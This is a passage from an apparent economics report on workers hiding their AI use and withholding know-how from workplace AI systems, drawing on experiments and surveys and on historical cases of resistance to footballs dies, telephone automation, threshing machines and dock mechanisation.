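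Workers had good reason to expect a penalty for using AI, because they imposed one when they evaluated others. Almog asked returning workers to score the profiles of 20 others, and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. Three extra uses of the AI's advice lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant response to AI use, 69 gave lower scores for it. These estimates imply a λ of about 0.36. For example, if the AI were right 85 percent of the time, a worker facing such evaluators would get the best score by following it only when she was less than 49 percent sure of her own answer. If she were 60 percent sure, she would score higher by ignoring the AI, even though its advice was much more likely to be correct.

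Almog also tried to reassure workers by telling half of the visible group that the HR specialist already knew all candidates had strong track records. He expected this to undo part of the effect, but it made no difference. Workers often said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they then tried to meet by using less AI.

An image-labelling task is a limited guide to other work. The AI was more accurate than every worker, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. Relying on AI less might improve the work of a lawyer or an engineer who can catch its errors. The job also took half an hour, and one sentence of reassurance is a poor substitute for years of working with the same manager. Many employers now praise staff for using AI, which could reverse the effect.

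Almog argues that the effect may be larger in ordinary workplaces, where the criteria for a good evaluation are vaguer. In a companion study, he found that people relied less on AI when others could see them using it, even when the observer had no influence over their pay. This lowered their chance of a bonus. The experiment is strong evidence that being watched can make people use AI less, but the 14 percent reduction may not apply to office work.

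### Hidden use and lost use

The workers in Almog's study could not use the AI in secret, because the system recorded every switch, so they could only use it less. An office worker with a chatbot on her phone can also hide her use. Fear of being judged can therefore lead workers both to use AI less and to hide some of the use that remains, so real adoption is lower than it would otherwise be but higher than the firm can see.

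Suppose that 60 of the 100 employees at a hypothetical firm would use AI if nobody minded. Of these, 35 use it openly, 15 use it secretly, and 10 avoid it because they don't want a reputation for needing help. The manager sees 35 users, but there are 50, and there could be 60. If she installs software that logs every use of AI, her count will be more accurate, but some of the secret users may stop using it. If she rewarded heavy use instead, employees would fill the logs with symbolic adoption.

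The best evidence on how employers' attitudes relate to use comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, such as software development, accounting and teaching. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or train staff to use them, 41 percent of workers had used one at work anyway. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing else, 76 percent had. Where employers also provided a company chatbot and training, 93 percent had.

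Some of the difference between 41 and 76 percent probably comes from workers who were waiting for permission. But employers may be more likely to encourage AI where it is already useful, and workers who like AI may be more likely to notice the encouragement. Many of the 41 percent may also have used chatbots openly, since only about 6 percent of workers said their employer prohibited their use.

Clear rules seem to reduce hiding, though employers often get them wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers tended to disclose AI use more readily when a client's policy encouraged using AI, but clients were more likely to demand disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned it. Workers also misread how much AI the policies allowed. For example, they considered drafting an email a minor use, but clients considered it a major one if the email was going to a customer.

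Hiding AI use keeps useful methods from spreading to other staff and discourages people from talking about AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, describes how concealment can make it normal for an organisation not to discuss AI at all. People then can't warn each other about the tool's mistakes. Colleagues may also become less willing to help in other ways. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people gave less help to co-workers who collaborated with AI.

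### Where the saved time goes

Hiding AI use affects output most if workers keep the time they save for themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users in their survey saved about 3 percent of their working hours on average, from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals. Workers who saved time could give more than one answer about how they used it. About 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks and 29 percent on more of the same task. Only 7 percent took longer or additional breaks, and 6 percent took more leisure.

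Workers may keep more of the time they save than the 85 percent figure suggests. That figure is a share of people, so it doesn't measure what share of the saved minutes went into other work. Workers may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they spend the time resting, for the same reason that students understate their use of ChatGPT.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35 percent involved reviewing AI output or checking that its use met ethical and legal standards. Teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, reported new work detecting AI-written homework, so the time AI saves one person can become extra work for another.

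Humlum and Vestergaard also linked their survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They found no effect of chatbots on either, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours or wage bills compared with others. However, the study could have missed a reduction in hours even if workers had used all the time they saved to work less. If 76 percent of workers in encouraging workplaces and 41 percent in the others each saved 3 percent of their hours, the difference between the two groups would be only about 1 percent. The researchers also had no data on firms' output after 2022, so they could not test whether workers produced more in the same hours.

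The findings on pay help explain why workers hide their AI use. Even workers who reported saving more than an hour a day saw no rise in earnings relative to similar non-users, and 97.7 percent of chatbot users said AI had not affected their pay. An employee who tells her manager that a task now takes half as long can expect more work without, so far, higher pay.

People who sell finished work have different incentives. A consultant who finishes a fixed-price job in three days and charges for five keeps the whole gain. If she spends the other two days on a second contract, the economy gets more output, even though her client's costs stay the same. If an employee does the same job in three days and keeps quiet for the other two, output rises only if she finds something useful to do with the time.

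Newer evidence on pass-through is thin. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia that found widespread AI adoption but little perceived effect on employment or productivity. Perceptions are a weak measure because managers can't report time savings they don't know about.

Much depends on the size of the savings, as another example shows. Suppose that half of a firm's 100 employees use AI, and each saves 3 percent of a 40-hour week. The 3 percent is a finding, and the other inputs are assumptions. Together the users save 60 hours, enough to raise output by 1.5 percent if they use all of it productively. If a third of them hide the time they save and use it to rest, and the others put half of theirs into work that adds nothing of value, only 20 hours become output. Output then rises by 0.5 percent, and pass-through is one third.

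Now suppose that AI agents, which can do much longer tasks than the chatbots of 2024, save each user a quarter of the working week, or 500 hours in total. At the same pass-through, output rises by about 4 percent, and the remaining 333 hours equal more than eight full-time jobs. Workers would find that much free time harder to hide, since a manager is more likely to notice someone with ten free hours a week than someone with one. But they would also have more to lose by revealing it, because the manager might conclude that the firm needed fewer people.

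## Do workers withhold know-how from systems that could replace them?

Employees who hide their AI use also hide how they use it. They can also keep what they know about their jobs out of the AI systems their employers are building. In experiments, workers become less willing to share their know-how when they learn that AI could use it to do their work, although most still share it. None of these experiments took place inside a firm, so it is uncertain how much know-how employers lose this way.

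### Why AI projects need what workers know

General-purpose AI models learn mostly from public text and code, which contain little of any one firm's tacit knowledge. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) presents tacit knowledge as what separates AI from traditional computing. Traditional software can do a task only if someone can state the rules, whereas an AI model learns from examples and can pick up some of what skilled people do without anyone explaining it.

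Workplaces constantly produce examples of work that AI can learn from. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes several sources. Call centres record conversations, and AI firms often ask for recordings of a company's best performers. Screen-recording software logs an employee's clicks as she files a report, and developers turn the log into a bot that repeats the clicks. The hospital system NYU Langone trained a language model called NYUTron on ten years of doctors' and nurses' notes.

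Know-how captured like this can help other staff. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

An employer can also capture know-how without training a model. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with one that grants the customer an approved hardship exception. The system logs both replies, a quality team turns the correction into a reference answer, and the assistant retrieves it for similar cases. Developers may later train the model on the two replies and build a successor from the result. While the correction is only stored and retrieved, the firm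 can trace it to the worker and delete it. Once the model has been trained on it, nobody can reliably separate it from everything else the model has learned.

Agent skills capture know-how more directly. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called COLLEAGUE.SKILL that builds a skill from one person's workplace materials. But a recording or an old report often shows what someone did but not why, so building a good skill may still require the expert's help.

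In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80 percent of workers said they had know-how about dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their employer's records. They may overrate their knowledge, and some of it may be ordinary facts that nobody has written down. About 60 percent also had work-relevant information in their personal AI prompt history. Hidden AI use can therefore withhold knowledge too, because prompts in a private chatbot account stay out of the employer's records.

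*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) reviews research on knowledge sharing and concludes that most tacit knowledge goes unshared for more ordinary reasons than deliberate withholding. People don't know who would benefit from it, are too busy to explain it, or work in places where nobody asks. If an AI project finds no documentation, the cause may be years of neglect, so the gap doesn't prove that workers are withholding what they know.

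### What workers say they would do

Cullen and her co-authors, economists at Harvard and MIT, have produced the most detailed study of whether workers hold back know-how because of AI. Their September 2025 and March 2026 drafts differ in their samples and main results.

The September draft reports an experiment with 1,039 full-time US workers, recruited in early 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each worker watched one of two animated videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long. Both videos described AI that handled customer calls, filed expense reports and made slides for consultants. Only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from records of people doing them, and that employers own those records. Before the videos, fewer than one in ten workers correctly answered all three questions about how much AI depends on data from people.

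The researchers then asked workers how willing they would be to share their know-how with their employer in five ways: recording a demonstration, writing detailed documentation, accepting more monitoring, handing over work-related messages from their personal accounts, and handing over AI prompts from those accounts. The average refusal rate across the five was 12.8 percent in the comparison group and 4.4 percentage points higher among workers who had learned about AI training. The draft correctly describes this as a 35 percent increase, but that sounds larger than a change from about one worker in eight refusing to about one in six.

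The result was clearest for documentation, which 14 percent of the informed group refused to write, compared with about 10 percent of the others. For recorded demonstrations, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Workers also said how they would behave if their employer monitored them more closely. The researchers combined their intentions to work more slowly, do worse work, and avoid monitored systems such as shared folders and official chat into one index. The index was nearly a fifth higher in the informed group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the difference came from avoiding monitored systems, and the intention to do worse work barely changed.

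All of these answers describe intentions. A worker who has just watched a video about AI learning from her data may guess what the researchers expect, and refusing a hypothetical request has no consequences for her. The sample was also unusual, since 72 percent of respondents managed someone and a third belonged to a union.

### What workers did when it was their own data

The researchers also tested real choices, which they could do because everyone in the sample earned some money from surveys. AI models can now imitate survey respondents, so survey data could help replace the people who provided it.

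In the September draft, the researchers asked participants for permission to use their answers to develop such a model. About 95 percent of the comparison group and 92 percent of the informed group agreed, a difference that was only marginally significant. Much of the informed group's caution about sharing with employers seems to have disappeared when the request was real.

The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute follow-up survey to train the model. The comparison group asked for $49 on average, and the informed group asked for $13 more. When the researchers warned that they might use other people's data if the price was too high, the comparison group asked for $37 and the gap shrank to $4. The answers varied so much that both gaps could be due to chance, but the warning reflects a problem in the researchers' theoretical model, where competition between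 workers makes their data cheap.

In the March 2026 draft, researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data, according to *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a summary of the draft from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Among those who had watched the video about AI training, 41 percent turned the money down, compared with 25 percent of the others. The group that watched the video was also significantly less willing to take part in future surveys at its usual rate of pay.

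This is the best evidence that workers act on the concern, but it doesn't show that resistance grew between the drafts. A quarter of the March comparison group refused to sell what 95 percent of the earlier comparison group had agreed to share, so the two requests probably differed.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary jobs. Survey-takers who refused gave up only $10 and had no boss to offend, yet 59 percent of the informed group took the money. Some people may have refused because the video made them worry about privacy, not about their future income. On the other hand, a skilled employee has far more to lose than a survey-taker and might hold out for much more than $10.

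### Why withholding can make sense

Cullen and colleagues use a model to show how ordinary self-interest can lead workers to withhold know-how. The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm and each worker agree on a wage, and then the worker decides how much know-how to put into the job. The firm doesn't know exactly what each worker knows, so it can't require that know-how by contract. Nor can the two sides commit in period one to a wage for period two.

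After the first period, the firm trains an AI on records of that period's work. A worker can produce at most θ, the AI could produce α without her, and she gets a share γ of the gain from employing her. Her wage in the second period is γ × (θ − α), or zero if the AI is better than she is. The AI lowers her wage even if the firm keeps her, because the firm would lose less if she left.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects both sides. Suppose a worker has 10 units of know-how, which produce 10 units of output each period, and she gets half the gain from employing her. For each unit of know-how she shares in period one, the AI can later produce 0.6 units of output without her.

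| Case | Worker, period one | Worker, period two | Firm, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| AI, and the worker suspects nothing | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| AI, and the worker can withhold freely | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without AI, the worker and the firm split 10 units equally in each period. If the worker suspects nothing, she shares all she knows, and the AI can produce 6 units without her. She then adds only 4 units, which she and the firm split equally, so her wage in period two falls from 5 to 2 and the firm keeps 8. Total output is still 10, because the AI is worse than the worker and the firm still employs her, so the AI's only effect in this case is to move 3 units from her to the firm.

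If the worker understands what the recordings are for, and loses nothing by withholding her know-how, she shares nothing in period one. The firm expects this and pays her nothing for that period. It also has no AI in period two, so they again split 10 units equally. Each earns 5 in total, less than if AI had never existed. A firm that foresaw this would want to promise not to train on its staff's work, but workers might not believe the promise.

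The example fits the conditions under which Cullen and colleagues prove that both sides must lose. Workers can withhold everything at no cost, each worker's contribution improves the AI, the AI never outperforms a worker, and neither side has all the bargaining power. The middle row also assumes that the period-one wage is set without regard to the AI. Under the model's rules, a worker who knew about the AI but could not withhold anything would bargain her period-one wage up to 8, which would exactly make up for her later loss. She could not do this if many colleagues knew the same things, because the firm could learn from them instead.

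The least realistic assumption is that withholding know-how takes no effort and carries no risk. In the model, the know-how a worker shares is the same thing as her output, so a worker who shares nothing also produces nothing, which any manager would notice. The general version of the model allows for this by including the effort and risk of withholding. In the example, each unit a worker withholds raises her later wage by 0.3, so she will withhold it only if the effort or risk matters less to her than that gain.

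How easily workers can withhold know-how depends on how the firm collects it. A worker can leave a document vague at almost no risk to herself, and may even save time. To withhold know-how on a recorded customer call, she has to handle the call badly where a supervisor can hear it. We should therefore expect more withholding from documents, interviews and agent skills than from recordings of everyday work. The survey answers are at least consistent with this, since learning about AI training made workers less willing to write documentation but hardly changed how well they said they would work.

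Workers seem to believe they have substantial flexibility in how much knowledge they share, according to CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Danielle Li at the University of Toronto. But the law gives them little control over recordings. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 75 percent of US firms collected data on workers through monitoring, and 90 percent of those firms gave workers no way to opt out.

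### Three remedies

Cullen and colleagues compare three policies that would remove the reason to withhold. A ban on workplace surveillance stops the firm from building the AI, returning the worker and the firm to the first row of the table. If the AI would have been worse than the worker, the ban doesn't reduce output, although it stops the firm from gaining 3 units at the expense of an unsuspecting worker. But if the AI could have produced 1.2 units for each unit shared, output in period two would be 10 with the ban instead of 12 without it.

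Another policy is individual ownership, under which each worker decides whether the firm may use her data, and at what price. About two thirds of workers favoured it, compared with just under half for each of the alternatives the researchers described. The support was not very strong, since 69 percent would neither give up pay for the policy nor ask for any.

Individual ownership ends withholding, because a worker who shares more has more to sell, but it may not protect her pay. Suppose three workers all know the same things, and the AI learns to produce 0.6 units for each unit the best of them shared. If one refuses to sell, the firm can still build the same AI from the other two, so each worker adds only 4 units in period two and earns 2. They end up no better off than the worker who suspected nothing. With the stronger AI, which produces 1.2 units for each unit shared, they would earn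 nothing in period two.

Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as a group, so no worker can weaken the others' position by selling her data separately. If they don't reach a deal, the firm gets neither their labour nor their data. With the weaker AI, each worker earns 5 in both periods, as she would without AI. With the stronger AI, each worker and the firm split 12 units equally in period two, so both do better than under a ban. Collective ownership is therefore the better policy in the model, although workers themselves liked it less.

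Collective ownership would be harder to run than the model implies. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a star salesperson's data may be worth far more than a beginner's, and the two could disagree about how to share the money. The legal basis is also weak, because US law generally treats what employees produce at work as the employer's property. Their model includes only one firm, and workers' refusal would give them less bargaining power if the firm could get similar know-how elsewhere.

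Actors have come closest to this arrangement. In 2023 their union, the Screen Actors Guild, won contract terms that bar studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. According to the legal scholar Ajunwa, some of the union's demands aimed to keep AI from capturing actors' work. Actors may have an advantage over many other workers, because a studio that wants a particular star's face can't get it from another actor, whereas a firm can often learn how to process invoices from any of several clerks.

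*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions. The model by Cullen and colleagues suggests that the effects would depend heavily on whether individuals or groups held those rights.

### When professionals could refuse to share a skill

Song and colleagues ran a test that looks more like an ordinary AI project. In June and July 2026 they recruited 61 online participants, at US$10 an hour, who worked full time in management, sales, human resources or marketing. Each did a simulated task from their own field. Salespeople, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salespeople were allowed to approve.

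Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. An AI model turned these responses into a draft skill containing about 15 pieces of know-how, which participants could correct. They then decided whether to let an organisation reuse the skill. The researchers told half of them that AI systems would use it and the other half that human professionals would.

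In the AI group, 23 of 30 people (76.7 percent) agreed to share, compared with 30 of 31 (96.8 percent) in the human group. The difference was statistically significant, but it would have narrowly missed the usual threshold if one more person in the AI group had agreed.

The researchers then asked the same question about a real public repository of professional skills. Sixty percent agreed to share with AI and 90.3 percent with humans, a larger and statistically stronger gap than before. People in the AI group were also less likely to release their written reasoning (43 percent compared with 84 percent), which an AI system would need to handle cases the original task did not cover.

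Only some of those who refused were protecting their jobs. Five people in the AI group raised the risk of replacement, compared with one in the human group. One worried about being replaced because "you have trained AI to replace your functions". Others doubted that AI could understand the nuances of a sensitive conversation, and several in both groups did not want to release private remarks about employees. People with these other concerns would probably still refuse if their jobs were guaranteed.

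The AI group cared more than the human group about getting credit for their know-how and being able to correct or withdraw it later. Payment and protection against replacement mattered about equally to both groups. Employers might therefore persuade some people to share by giving them more control, although participants only predicted what would make them more willing.

Participants in the study may have been more willing to share what they knew than they would be at work. They had spent about half an hour on an invented case, so they were not giving away years of experience, and they may have seen sharing as part of a paid study. The researchers also described the AI only in general terms, so participants may have imagined anything from a search tool to an agent that could do their job. On the other hand, an employee whose manager asks her to write a skill may find it much harder to refuse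 than the participants did.

### Surveys of hoarding and hiding

The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany. According to HRD's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity*, 35 percent were hoarding knowledge for fear of being replaced, and 38 percent were reluctant to train colleagues in areas they saw as personal strengths.

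The 35 percent figure for hoarding is hard to reconcile with another result from the same survey. TechRadar's *Workers are 'gatekeeping' skills to protect their jobs* reports that only about one in five respondents felt stressed or anxious that AI could replace them. If fear of AI caused the hoarding, we would expect at least as many people to report the fear as the hoarding. The hoarding question may have picked up people who are a little guarded about their expertise, as many were before AI.

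Adaptavist also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it advises companies on digital transformation. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the company's recommendations include presenting AI as a help to staff and investing in training. Reluctance to train a colleague is weak evidence about withholding know-how from AI, since a colleague can also take someone's job.

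Researchers were studying knowledge hiding, or deliberately concealing knowledge from colleagues, well before generative AI. Sundaresan cites studies that found it widespread and linked it to competition, hostility at work, and a feeling of owning what one knows. Ekelhart and colleagues cite recent work that connects it to insecurity about AI and the threat of automation. But this kind of research usually relies on questionnaires, so people who are unhappy at work may report both more insecurity and more hiding without one causing the other. The findings also may not apply to withholding knowledge from AI systems, since an employee who won't help a rival may be happy to let the company record her calls.

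Monitoring may also affect sharing, but the evidence is mixed. Sundaresan describes a study of military officers in which close monitoring reduced knowledge sharing by damaging supervisors' relationships with their staff. In a 2026 study, employees tended to share more when monitoring was meant to help them develop, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect. Meta's employees feared that their company was recording them to train their replacements, and workers would probably see that kind of monitoring as closer to a threat than to help.

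### What limits withholding

Ekelhart and colleagues point out that people who use an AI assistant teach it as they go, through their instructions, examples and corrections. Workers who want to keep all of that back may have to give up the tool and whatever time it saves. As AI agents become able to do longer tasks, a worker who refuses to teach them will lose more each day, but teaching them will also put more of her job at risk.

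Some workers keep sharing their know-how because they need the income. In a survey of US data workers, who prepare and check the material AI models learn from, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The figure comes from the union CWA, which campaigns for these workers. Data workers are paid to teach AI, so they can hardly withhold their know-how and keep the job.

The effect of refusals also depends on how many workers share the same know-how. As a rough illustration, suppose that each worker independently refuses to share with AI 23 percent of the time, the rate in the organisational test by Song and colleagues. If only one person knows how to handle a problem, there is a 23 percent chance that the AI project never gets that knowledge. If two people know, the chance that both refuse is about 5 percent, and with three it is about 1 percent. At the 41 percent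 refusal rate from the $10 offer, the chances with two and three people are about 17 and 7 percent.

Real refusals would not be independent, since colleagues talk to each other and a union could make them all refuse together. But the calculation shows why the same refusal rate could barely slow one project and stop another. If only one engineer can repair an old billing system, nobody else can supply the know-how she withholds. She is also in the best position to ask for more money in return, as the model by Cullen and colleagues implies, so her employer may be able to pay her to share know-how it could not otherwise record.

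## How much did workers slow earlier technologies?

The experiments on withholding know-how from AI took place outside firms, but the history of earlier technologies shows what workers did inside them and how long new machines took to spread. Most technologies spread slowly, so a long delay doesn't prove that workers resisted. *Technology Adoption* (McCune 2008) reports an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that the average country took 47 years to adopt a typical technology. A 1961 study cited in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues 2017) found that more than ten years passed before half of the major US iron and steel firms had adopted important processes that all of them eventually used. For each technology, we therefore have to ask how much of the delay workers caused.

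### A better die for cutting footballs

The clearest evidence that workers can block a useful technology comes from Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which cutters stamp out of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons don't fit together neatly, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet. Atkin and colleagues designed a die that cut about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250. The new die reduced total costs by roughly 1 percent, in an industry where profit margins are about 8 percent. The median firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

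In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a half-hour demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave 18 others $300 in cash and 79 nothing. They expected the first group to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had received nothing had also done so, after buying its own die.

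The researchers asked 18 of the firms that had not adopted the die why they hadn't, and ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90 percent of firms in Sialkot paid cutters by the piece. The new die would save the owner leather, but it slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would lose pay. One cutter, who told his boss that the die wouldn't work, explained to Marketplace in *We don't hate change, sometimes change hates us* (2014): "For us cutters, this means lower daily wages." Another told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from each sheet, then told the owner he got "only 2 to 4".

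Owners could have solved the problem cheaply. Cutters' wages made up less than 1 percent of costs, so even if the die doubled the time needed to cut pentagons, paying cutters for the extra time would have raised the median firm's costs by only 0.15 percent. The firm that bought its own dies, one of the largest in the city, already paid cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus. Atkin and colleagues suggest that other owners either didn't think of changing how they paid cutters or didn't consider it worth the trouble.

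Owners believed cutters who had a reason to mislead them. The study explains this with a model in which a new die may be slower with no savings, slower with savings, or faster. The cutter wants only the faster die. The owner wants both the faster die and the slower one that saves money, so the cutter's advice is right for her in two cases out of three, and she does better by listening to him than by guessing. But he will talk her out of the slower die that saves money. If his pay rose when the die turned out to cut costs, he would recommend that one too.

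In September 2013 the researchers tested a version of this remedy on the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. At 15 firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings ($150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer) for showing the owner that they could use the die. They also explained the conflict over pay to the owners of these firms. They reminded the other 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered them another demonstration. Thirteen firms in each of these two groups had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 where workers were offered the bonus had adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group had.

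The sample is small, but the result held up in statistical tests designed for small samples. The researchers offered the bonus together with the explanation, so the money may not account for the whole effect. The offer raised adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points from a base of 16 percent, which means that about a third of the firms that would not otherwise have adopted did so. Some of the remaining non-adoption was probably due to resistance that a month's pay could not overcome. One cutter refused because the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future", and he expected his boss not to pay him for the extra panels. Other firms said they had too few orders to try the die.

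The die did not threaten anyone's job and, if anything, would have created slightly more work for cutters by slowing them down. Workers who expect a technology to replace them could reasonably ask for far more than a month's pay. But workers also hide information when only their pay rate is at stake. Atkin and colleagues describe research going back to the 1890s on piece-rate workers who concealed how fast they could work so that employers would not cut the rate. An employee who hides the time she saves with AI is doing much the same thing.

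### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

The American telephone company AT&T took far longer to adopt a technology that did eliminate jobs. Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service had reached 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the company replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

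Operators had good reason to object. They made up more than half of AT&T's workforce in the 1920s, and the number of operators in a typical smaller city fell by nearly half when dial service arrived. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that women who were operators when their city switched to dial were more likely than others to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. Newspapers reported the job losses, and Congress held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union.

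But Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay mainly to the technology and to the way AT&T had built its business around operators. Company tests in the early 1900s found that automatic switches neither saved much money nor gave better service. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who didn't know a number and handled emergencies. Replacing them required new telephones, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings. Callers identified exchanges by name, which they could not dial until someone had the idea of printing letters next to the numbers on the dial.

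The researchers use a model to show why a firm in this position might change nothing for years. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of connecting calls. Automating both tasks reduces the activity's cost by α, half of it from each task. The activity also costs β less if both tasks are manual or both are automated. A firm that automates only the connecting of calls therefore saves α/2 but loses the saving of β. Suppose the activity costs 1 before any savings, α is 0.3, and β is 0.2 (invented values). It then costs 0.80 with both tasks manual, 0.85 with only the calls automated, and 0.50 with both automated. Automating only the calls would raise the firm's costs even before it paid for the machines.

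The size of each local market explains much of the remaining delay. A telephone exchange with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so manual service became very expensive in large cities but stayed cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500. Trouble finding enough operators gave AT&T another reason to automate. One official warned in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women it considered suitable.

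Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure how much the union or public criticism slowed AT&T, so they can't rule out some effect. They point out that replacing manual exchanges also took 64 years in the UK and 79 in Australia, counting from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one. The state ran the telephone service in both countries, so AT&T's management or regulation is unlikely to explain the delay, though operators in those countries may have resisted too. The close match between city size and the timing of dial service is better evidence against a large effect from resistance, because we would expect it if AT&T automated first where it would save the most.

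### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, are the best-known opponents of new technology, but there is more detailed evidence on the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times.

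Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to trace threshing machines across 9,674 English and Welsh parishes. There were more than 3,000 incidents of unrest between 1830 and 1832, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in the others. To test whether the machines caused the riots, the researchers compared parishes by soil, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, but had not had more unrest before 1830.

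It is harder to tell whether the riots delayed the machines. The threshing machine, which Andrew Meikle invented in 1786, spread slowly at first because it was expensive and unreliable, so the riots can't explain its slow adoption in the early decades. Voth and Caprettini (2017) studied the later decades in a discussion paper also called *Rage Against the Machines*, revised in 2019. They counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853 and found that a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42 percent more machines than a parish that had experienced one, which means riot parishes adopted about 30 percent fewer.

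This is the only estimate here of how much violent resistance slowed a technology, and it is shaky. The two economists left it out of the 2020 article. They could compare parishes only by their distance from the riots, and places that rioted may have differed in other ways that made machines less attractive, such as lower winter wages. Advertisements also miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, advertisements for one had appeared in only 36. If farmers near the riots became more reluctant to advertise their machines, the estimate would exaggerate the delay.

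The labourers had little protection. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The labourers' other option was to leave. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could find other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this comparison as suggestive, since they could not use differences in soil to check it.

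### How West Coast employers bought out the dockers' rules

Dockworkers on the US West Coast, who had a union and a contract, got a much better deal. Before 1960, their rules limited how much cargo a crane could lift at a time, set the number of workers in each gang and could require dockworkers to handle the same cargo more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the employers and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), removed or relaxed these rules and let employers introduce labour-saving machines.

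In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed longshoremen pay for a certain number of hours each week if machines reduced their work, but not if trade declined. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. If the union stopped work in violation of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

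The agreement limited what employers had to pay by covering only workers already fully registered, a group that would shrink as people left. It also protected the union's hold on the work, because employers could drop dock jobs they considered unnecessary but had to use longshoremen for any they wanted done. Some dockers were worse off under the deal. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Carlsson and Stallone describe it as the union's submission to a speed-up of work and say it divided the workforce into new ranks.

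It is hard to know how much the agreement sped up mechanisation. Air Freight News (2023) contrasts the West Coast ports, which gained greatly from container shipping in the 1960s, with East and Gulf Coast ports, where union members resisted automation. But trade with Asia was also growing, and the West Coast would have gained from that anyway. Containers also needed new ships, ports and cranes, so a port could be slow to adopt them even with a willing workforce.

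The payment did not settle the matter permanently. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) was still citing the 1960 agreement as proof of a long tradition of modernisation in a letter about Pier 400, a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. In 2023, according to Air Freight News, resistance to automation was helping to delay a new contract between the same employers and union. The employers had paid in 1960 to end particular work rules, and the union could bargain again when they wanted a different kind of machine.

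### Organised interests across countries

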